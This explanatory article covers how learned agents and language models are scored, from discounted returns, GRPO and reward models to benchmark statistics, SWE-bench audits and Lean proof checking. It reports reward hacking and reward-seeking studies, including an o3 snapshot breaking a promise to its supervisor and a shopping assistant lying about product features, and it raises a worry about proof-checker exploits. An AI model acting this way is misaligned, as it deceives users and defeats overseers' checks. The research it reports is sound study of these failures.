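# How learned agents are scored, and why human tasks such as conversation are hard to score

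## Agents, rewards and scores: the basic notions

A learned agent is a computer program that acquires its behaviour through practice. Engineers write the procedure that trains it, not the individual chess moves or chat replies it produces. In this procedure, called reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a number for how well it did, and the procedure adjusts the program so that the number tends to go up. After training, people use numbers of the same kind to judge how good the program is and whether it is better than competing programs.

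A lot depends on where an agent's score comes from. In chess, the rules determine it. Nobody has a score that reliably tracks the quality of a friendly conversation, though companies still train chat assistants on scores. The subject therefore raises two questions: what a good score makes possible, and why some tasks lack one.

### Agents, policies and episodes

An agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and so changes what happens next. Whatever it acts on is its environment. Knox gives some simple examples in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. An agent in a grid of cells observes which cell it occupies and moves one cell up, down, left or right. A board-game agent observes the position and makes a legal move. A robot arm observes its joints and a camera image, and chooses an acceleration for each joint.

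An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Given what the agent has observed, the policy returns an action or, more often, a probability for each possible action. Training changes this rule, not the environment. An episode is one complete run from a starting situation to an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze. Episodes can vary in length. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot, where the length of a conversation depends on what the program writes and how the user responds.

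### Reward and return

A reward is the number an agent receives for a step or for a whole episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less. If an episode has $T$ steps with rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_{T-1}$, the return from the start is

$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. When $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and when $\gamma = 0$, only the first reward counts.

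Take a grid of three cells by three, with the agent in one corner and the exit in the opposite one. Every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent is out. The shortest route takes four moves, so its undiscounted return is −4. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is

$$G_0 = -1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 = -3.439$$

Working backwards from the exit is often easier, because the return from any step equals the reward at that step plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next one: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. One move from the exit, the return is −1. Two moves away, it is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9.

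| Moves to the exit | Return, $\gamma = 1$ | Return, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −3 | −2.71 |
| 4 | −4 | −3.439 |
| 5 | −5 | −4.095 |
| 6 | −6 | −4.686 |

An agent that takes a step, goes back and starts again needs six moves and scores lower in both columns. Maximising the return therefore means leaving quickly, as the designer intended. Discounting can produce a preference for speed even without a penalty per move. In Murphy's example, the only reward is a 1 at the end and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so an agent that arrives after 15 steps gets 0.86 and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. The designer has to decide how heavily to weigh the distant future, which is hard for some tasks.

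The environment or the policy usually involves chance, so the algorithm tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Knox recommends rewards whose expected return has a plain meaning. If the reward is −1 per move, the expected return is minus the average number of moves to the exit. If the reward is 1 for winning a board game and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning.

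### How the number changes the agent

A reinforcement learning algorithm repeatedly tries actions, scores the results, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room near 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is roughly random and the temperature swings wildly. Some stretches score higher because the heater happened to be on while the room was cold. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the policy (its parameters) to make the actions from those stretches more likely. After many episodes, the thermostat has learned to heat the room when it is cold and leave the heater off when it is warm, without an engineer programming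 that rule.

### When the agent is a language model

A language model is a network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the prompt is the observation, and researchers usually treat the whole reply as a single action. Lambert lists how this differs from the thermostat. The model starts out competent because it has already been trained on text. Its reply does not determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. The whole reply gets one reward, usually without discounting, so an episode is often a single step and the return is that reward. Murphy also gives an equivalent token-by-token description, in which each token is an action and the reward is 0 until the last token, which receives the score for the entire reply. Either way, a 500-word reply gets a single score,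 which does not show how much each sentence contributed to it.

One way round this is to compare replies to the same prompt. Murphy describes a method called GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers, often about eight. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and score 1, and the other six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, each differs from the average by zero, so that prompt contributes nothing to training.

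The mathematics example relies on a verifiable reward, which is a reward based on a mechanical check. The check may compare the answer with a known one, run unit tests (small programs that test whether code does what it should), or verify a proof with a proof checker. Many requests to a chat assistant cannot be checked this way, so developers commonly use a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate a response. Lambert treats this as a basic change to the setup. In standard reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the environment, whereas designers build a reward model and can get it wrong.

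Conversations of several turns are even harder. Each reply affects what the user writes next, in ways nobody can fully predict, and the reward may arrive late. Murphy points out that methods like GRPO need to make repeated attempts from the same starting point. That is easy when the task is to answer a question, but much harder in the middle of a conversation with a real person, who will not repeat it for each attempt.

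### Training reward, evaluation metric, true objective and learned goals

People use words like "score" and "objective" loosely for four different things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The training reward is the number the algorithm uses to change the policy. The evaluation metric is the number people use to judge the finished agent. One can change without the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earns part of its reward for putting its answer in the required format and part for being correct. If the problems are too hard for the model, it can earn only the format points, so the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Someone who watched only the total reward would think the model was making progress.

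Researchers sometimes use the same number to train an agent and to evaluate it. Among the autonomous driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight added hints about good driving to the reward. Three of those eight reported performance as accumulated reward. Any fault in the reward then carries over into the evaluation, where it is harder to notice.

The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for it. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective. For language models, the true objective is what a human ultimately wants. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), nobody can observe that directly, so training uses a learned proxy. Proxies can also go wrong where people broadly agree about what they want. Knox compares a car that drives well until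 it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. If a reward gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that completes four stretches and then crashes scores +3, while the parked car scores 0. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crashing car higher, though presumably none of their designers would prefer it.

The trained agent also ends up with goals of its own, but nothing in the procedure directly makes the reward one of them. The algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores, and several different goals may lead to the same scores.

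Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure in a replication, and also that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

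Here, an agent's "goal" means the objective that best describes its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions could fit, such as heading for a tall wall, but their further tests favoured "go right".

A language model can learn to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's model o3. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one version, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. The model then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time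 when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader later in training.

These snapshots had received no safety training, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold for models in public use. More generally, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the designers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Distinguishing them requires a test in which the two goals lead to different actions, because both models can earn a high reward in training and in any evaluation that rewards the same things.

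### Tasks that bring their own score

In a board game, the training reward, the evaluation metric and the true objective are nearly the same. The agent gets 1 for a win, training raises its probability of winning, and anyone can check the result by playing it against opponents and counting its wins. The agent may still have learned to pursue something else, as in CoinRun. Knox easily fills in the reward for a grid and a board game. For a language model answering a human, Knox's slide lists the prompt and any previous text as the observation, the response as the action, and three question marks for the reward.

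Leike, Krueger and colleagues gave an early and clear statement of this problem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), starting from the same contrast between games and real tasks. Games are useful for research, they wrote, because progress is easy to measure. Atari games keep a score, and board games or competitive video games end with a winner, which helps researchers compare algorithms. Real tasks, from ordering food and answering emails to software engineering and running a business, do not come "readily equipped with a reward function". The objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. They also thought the existing substitutes were inadequate. BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, was in their view a poor proxy that produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly.

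Part of that list has since changed. Unit tests now provide a verifiable reward for much of programming, though only for the qualities that tests can capture. Chat has no equivalent, and Lambert still starts from the premise that no universally good reward function for chatbots exists. In Lambert's account, training assumes that ratings from people labelling responses in a controlled setting reflect what users want.

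The 2018 proposal, reward modelling, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A user gives feedback on what the agent did, and a reward model learns from that feedback to predict the user's verdict. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, while the user keeps giving feedback on its new behaviour. The user does not have to demonstrate the task, work out which action led to which result, or comment on every attempt.

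Leike and colleagues based reward modeling on two assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The second assumption is plausible for a lot of work, since a reader can recognise a clear explanation without being able to write one. But a bare yes-or-no answer to a difficult question is about as hard to check as to produce. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also lists reasons why people may struggle to judge an outcome, including technical complexity and delayed effects. Delayed effects matter for conversation because a user can say at once whether a chat was pleasant but may need weeks to find out whether its advice was good.

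Even a correct reward would not guarantee the right agent. The same researchers call the difference between the reward that designers supply and the one the agent seems to be optimising the "reward-result gap". It can arise because training stalls or the agent explores too little. They did not promise that reward modelling would succeed. They considered only one agent with one user, and set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. A company that trains a single chat assistant for millions of people has to answer both questions.

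## How a common score makes algorithms comparable

In the 1960s, speech recognition had no common score like the win count of a board game. Laboratories tended to test their own systems on their own recordings, so outsiders could not tell whether one method was better than another, or whether the field was making progress. The field eventually addressed this by adopting a shared task, shared data and a single scoring procedure. Much of today's testing of AI systems descends from this approach.

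### From Pierce's attack to the common task

*Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015) begins its account with John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee on machine translation whose report led US funders to abandon the subject for more than 20 years. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he wrote that speech recognition researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his view, they built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything definite from the work, which he called "an experience, not an experiment".

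Pierce complained that a machine could not take dictation in general without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also objected to the field's methods, since money was going to whoever made the most glamorous promises. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried a speech understanding project from 1972 to 1975 and cut it off as a failure. By Liberman's account, there was then no US research funding for speech recognition until 1986.

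Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed the programme that restarted it. His design dealt with the complaint about method and left the technical one to be settled by results. It had these parts:

- A detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it, which the organisers worked out with the researchers and published before anything else.
- Automatic scoring software, which a neutral body (NIST, the US standards institute) wrote, maintained and published at the start.
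- Shared data for training systems and for trying them out during development.
- Separate test data, which the organisers withheld and used only for periodic public evaluations.

Participants also had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to each other when the results came out. Many researchers disliked the arrangement. Liberman reports one complaint: "It's like being in first grade again." Sceptics who shared Pierce's view said that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline.

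The common score let funders see whether they were getting anything for their money. Less obviously, it also helped researchers, because the scoring software was automatic and public. They could change a system, run the scorer on the development data and see immediately whether the change had helped. People who had objected to two official tests a year began testing their own systems every hour. A panel of human listeners could not have scored systems that often. Reinforcement learning needs scoring that takes even less time and effort, because training can take many thousands of attempts.

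Researchers who test their systems every hour can mistake luck for improvement, which is why the organisers kept some data back. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a system on the same 500 development questions, and every version would get 90% of answers right in the long run. Chance alone typically moves each result by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. If those chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5% on average, but it will still average only 90% on fresh questions.

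Liberman measures the change in habits by comparing two conferences. At a 1983 meeting on applied language processing, none of the 34 presentations used a published data set or a formal evaluation metric. At the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, all 274 used published data and evaluation methods. These counts show how completely researchers adopted the method, but not how much of the later progress it caused, because computers also became far faster over the same period and digital text far more plentiful. Liberman lists both as reasons why language technology works, though he thinks the cultural change was probably more important. Many of the method's principles are also older than the programme. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace them to a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition by Bill Highleyman, who shared his data with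 other researchers by post.

### When two scores are comparable

Researchers now call a shared test of this kind a benchmark. In its classic form, as Freiesleben and Zezulka define it, a benchmark consists of a problem, a data set with separate training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking. The score is an average over the evaluation questions:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

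Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference between them, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. People want to know the expected error, the average penalty over all the questions the model could have been asked.

The average error on a test is a fair estimate of the expected error under three conditions. The test data must be independent of the models, so the models can't be trained on it. The questions must be drawn independently from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them.

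The number of questions a test needs depends on how close the competitors are. A model that gets 90% of 500 questions right has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.6 points. If a rival got 92% on a different test of 500 questions, the margin on the 2-point difference would be about ±3.5. On a shared test, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 30 of those and the rival answers 20 of them correctly, the margin shrinks to about ±2.1. The 2-point difference is still just within the margin, but sharing the test data makes the comparison more precise as well as fairer.

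Comparing finished agents requires only enough test episodes, but comparing learning algorithms also requires several complete training runs of each. Training involves chance, so the same algorithm can produce a good agent in one run and a mediocre one in the next.

### Agreeing on a procedure and measuring the right thing

These conditions allow a conclusion about a particular problem, metric and population of questions. The score may still lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what people take it to measure, even if laboratories agree completely on the procedure.

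Word error rate, the standard metric for speech recognition, is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Suppose the speaker says the six-word sentence "the meeting is not on Tuesday". One system omits "not" and writes "the meeting is on Tuesday", for an error rate of 17%. Another writes "a meeting is not on a Tuesday", with one substitution and one insertion, for 33%. The first system has the better score, but anyone relying on the transcript to plan the week would prefer the second, because the first reverses the meaning of the sentence.

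Averaged over thousands of sentences, word error rate probably tracks usefulness quite well, since a system that gets more words right usually preserves more of the meaning. But that is an additional claim that needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from educational testing the idea that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same number can be valid for one purpose and not for another. In their example of a weather forecasting benchmark, the score may be good enough for engineers who want to know if a new method is an advance. A government choosing a forecasting system to act on also needs better scores to lead to better decisions.

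A company could easily write a procedure for scoring friendly conversation by using the same prompts and judges for every agent and publishing the formula. The results would be comparable, but they wouldn't show whether the agent with the highest score was the best conversationalist.

### Eight games and three averages

Researchers who test game-playing agents usually rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, then combine the rescaled scores into a summary across games. Suppose three agents play eight games. Agent A scores 1.0 on all eight. Agent B scores 0.5 on seven and 10 on the eighth, where it has found a very high-scoring strategy. Agent C scores 1.0 on five and 0 on three.

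| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

B has by far the highest mean, (7 × 0.5 + 10) / 8 = 1.69, although it plays worse than A on seven of the eight games. The median, which is the midpoint of the sorted scores, is higher for A than for B. But A and C have the same median, even though C fails completely at three games. The interquartile mean is the average of the scores that remain after the lowest and highest quarters are discarded. For B that leaves four scores of 0.5, and for C it leaves 0, 1, 1 and 1, so A comes out ahead of both.

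The interquartile mean is probably the sensible choice here for a general game-player, but choosing it is still a judgement about what to value. If the eighth game were the only one with commercial use, its score of 10 would be the one that mattered, but the interquartile mean excludes it.

### Rankings drawn from a handful of runs

The choice of average also affects how much luck influences the result. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that researchers typically did only three to ten training runs per task, mainly because the runs required so much computing. Five runs on each of the 50 or so standard Atari games took more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Papers usually gave a single mean or median with no margin of error.

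Their test case was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an algorithm learns from only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. The researchers ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

The medians varied widely. Some published figures were well above the algorithm's average, and others were well below it. An algorithm called DER had looked worse than one called OTR, but the fuller data suggested it may be better. The researchers estimated that a dependable median requires 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that people in the field had informally assumed. When they artificially raised one set of scores by 25%, it took 25 runs for the median to show the improvement reliably. For a 10% improvement, it took 100 runs.

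Differences in procedure distorted comparisons at least as much. Papers usually reported an agent's performance at the end of training, but some reported a maximum instead, such as the best score reached at any point during training. The published result for an algorithm called CURL used a maximum of this kind and put CURL ahead of DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published figure, so CURL's apparent lead came from the scoring procedure.

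They recommended two practices that do not require 100 runs. The first is to report the interquartile mean, which stabilizes with far fewer runs than the median. The second is to report a range instead of a single number. The range comes from bootstrapping, in which a computer randomly redraws the available runs thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and records how much the summary score changes.

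It is rarely practical to repeat the whole training of the largest language models even five times. Researchers therefore mostly compare particular finished models, which does not show whether the same training method would produce an equally good model a second time.

### What happens when one success is not enough

The rule for counting successes can matter as much as the average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

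On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The researchers then asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

The formula shows why the drop is so steep. If a model answers a question correctly $c$ times out of $n$, the chance that $k$ of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

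$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its single-try accuracy is 83%. The chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. With one wrong answer in six, the model loses two-thirds of its credit for that question, and two-thirds of its credit for the whole family if the other three questions are perfect.

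If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors cluster. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the rest from questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
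|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The stricter rule mostly kept the models in the same order but widened the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points under the looser rule and 29.4 under the stricter one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon swap places, but the stricter scores have margins of ±6.4 points, so the swap could easily be chance. Smaller rules also affect the scores. For example, the researchers count a refusal to answer as a failure, reasoning that nothing in the test warrants refusing. Without that rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.

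The single-try rate is more useful to someone who will read the answer and can ask again, and the stricter rate to someone building an unattended process that makes the same kind of judgement all day. Neither rate estimates how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of slightly older ones had got wrong. The grading also depends on a language model that compares each answer with a reference, although a check with a second company's model found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong were possibly defensible.

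### Whether a ranking carries over to another test

Image recognition benchmarks were more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how accurate each model would be on other data. Accuracy often changed considerably when researchers made even minor changes to the test data, but the order of the models usually stayed the same. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reviews this evidence, including earlier work by Salaudeen and Hardt showing that rankings on ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, held up under major changes to the dataset. If new pictures are harder for every model by a similar amount, all the scores fall but the ranking does not change.

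Language models did not follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues ranked 61 of them on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for random rankings. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed only slightly more, with tests of language understanding averaging 0.54.

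The researchers attribute the disagreement between benchmarks to unequal preparation. An image recognition contest gave everyone the same training pictures, but developers of language models choose their own training text, often without disclosing it, and some of it resembles particular tests. A weaker model may therefore score higher on a test because it trained on more text like it. To make preparation equal, the researchers trained each model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it, which produced 1,464 separately trained models. Average agreement rose to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For one set of factual questions, average agreement with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

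This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence about the leading systems, since the models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Some of the agreement probably comes from size alone, because almost any fair test will rank a 14-billion-parameter model above a 70-million-parameter one. The method also measures how good a model could become at a task after training for it, which is useful to an engineer choosing a model to adapt. But a person who opens a chat assistant gets the model as it is, so the conflicting rankings are still the relevant ones for that person.

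### How far to trust a mechanical check

All of this assumes that individual answers are marked correctly. Mechanical checks are the best candidates for this, but they range from almost completely reliable to rather poor.

Proof checking is one of the strongest forms of scoring. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to referee by reading. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

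The certification had four parts. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

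There are so many checkers because kernels, like other programs, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was wrong. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a gap in the kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old version of the main independent checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving the bug report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional checkers, including one with a formal proof that it is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. Breitner (2026), who supervised the AI that wrote that checker, reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI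 agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Unprompted exploitation was therefore a theoretical worry, but a system trained on proof-checking rewards could earn them by finding such a bug.

With several checkers in place, the weakest point is the statement of the theorem, and this is the validity problem again. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which in Lean includes zero, so the version is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and only a human who knows both the mathematics and the language will notice that it is the wrong one.

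More innocent mismatches are common. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. In one case the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the code covers only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but "checked in Lean" could easily mislead a reader. Longer statements are harder to check. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in a well-vetted library, but a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's writer had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

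Software tests are a much weaker check, because they try a program on a limited number of cases. SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard measure of programming ability for about a year and a half, has 500 problems taken from real bug reports in public software projects. A model is given the report and the code and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the change that the project's own programmers made. Before OpenAI released the set in 2024, it paid to have each problem reviewed by three engineers.

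In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One bug report described a single fault, but the tests covered three because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

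These 138 problems were the hard ones, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could legitimately pass those, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, only about three points above the best published result at the time, 80.9%. Because OpenAI started from problems that models failed, the audit could find tests that are too strict but would miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass those.

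The audit found a second fault, which raises scores instead of lowering them. The problems and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. With a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly. It also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. This exposure in training violates the first condition for comparison, that the evaluation data be independent of the models.

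In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold that human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible for machines. They use this audit to argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of growing ability. They are right that contaminated scores don't reliably measure skill. But most of the flaws in the 59.4% are tests that reject correct work, which makes models look worse than they are. The audit gives reason to suspect that scores may be too high or too low, but little reason to think the models cannot program.

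OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit and withdrew the recommendation. Automated reviewers judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. This time the flaws included tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. A broken task can deny a model credit for a correct fix or give it credit for an incomplete one, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out or to affect every model equally.

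## Measuring the consequences of an action

A proof checker can check a proof immediately, but much of what makes advice to a person good or bad happens after the advice is given. To turn those later events into a number, somebody has to decide which effects to record and for how long, what to compare the result with, and how to divide the credit when several actions contributed. People who agree about everything that happened can still reach opposite verdicts on an action if they differ on any one of these decisions.

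### Which effects, and over what period

Suppose a user shows a chat assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. The assistant can praise the plan or point out the flaw. Someone then scores how well things are going for the user at each of four turns. If the assistant praises the plan, the first score is 5, but the next three are 1, 1 and 1 as the flaw causes trouble. If it points out the flaw, the first score is 2 because the user is disappointed, and the next three are 3, 3 and 3.

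The horizon is the period over which effects count. If it covers only one or two turns, flattery scores higher, and if it covers three or four, candour does. A discount factor has a similar effect but works gradually. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the returns are

$$5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 5.875 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 4.625$$

| What counts | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
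| First turn only | 5 | 2 |
| Two turns | 6 | 5 |
| Three turns | 7 | 8 |
| Four turns | 8 | 11 |
| Four turns, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 5.88 | 4.63 |
| Four turns, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 7.44 | 9.32 |

The two replies tie at a discount factor of about 0.69. A factor of $\gamma$ gives an effective horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns, which is about two turns at 0.5 and ten at 0.9. Nothing in the conversation determines the right value.

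A long horizon doesn't help if the score measures the wrong effect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping assistants and recorded two scores. One was the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The other, which they called true utility, was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, buying a suitable television for $500 when the cheapest suitable one was $400 would score 0.8. The assistant could see the full table of products and features, but the customer had to ask the assistant about them.

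Another language model simulated the customers in the main experiments. When the customers gave feedback right after the chat, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while their true utility fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did.

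The researchers then delayed the feedback. Before the customer judged the assistant, a model simulated the purchase and showed the customer whether the product met the need. True utility and satisfaction now both rose during training. The simulated outcome does not depend on how the assistant described the product, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. A study with human participants also found improvements on both measures. The method works well in a shop because a table of facts shows whether the product was suitable. A friendly chat has no such table, so simulating its later effects would require some other source of facts.

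### Compared with what

A good result does not show that the action caused it. If a sad user's mood goes from 4 to 7 out of 10 after an assistant's reply, it might have gone to 6 anyway. The counterfactual baseline is the result that would have followed from some alternative, and the effect of the action is the difference:

$$\text{effect of } a = \mathbb{E}[G \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{alternative}]$$

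Here $\mathbb{E}[G]$ is the expected return. In the example, the reply was worth +1 compared with saying nothing. If the assistant's usual reply would have brought the mood to 6.5, the actual reply was worth +0.5 compared with the usual one. If the best possible reply would have brought the mood to 8, the actual reply was worth −1 compared with the best. To find out whether the assistant helps at all, a designer needs the comparison with saying nothing. Training mostly uses the comparison with the usual reply, as GRPO does when it subtracts the group's average, and researchers call the result the advantage.

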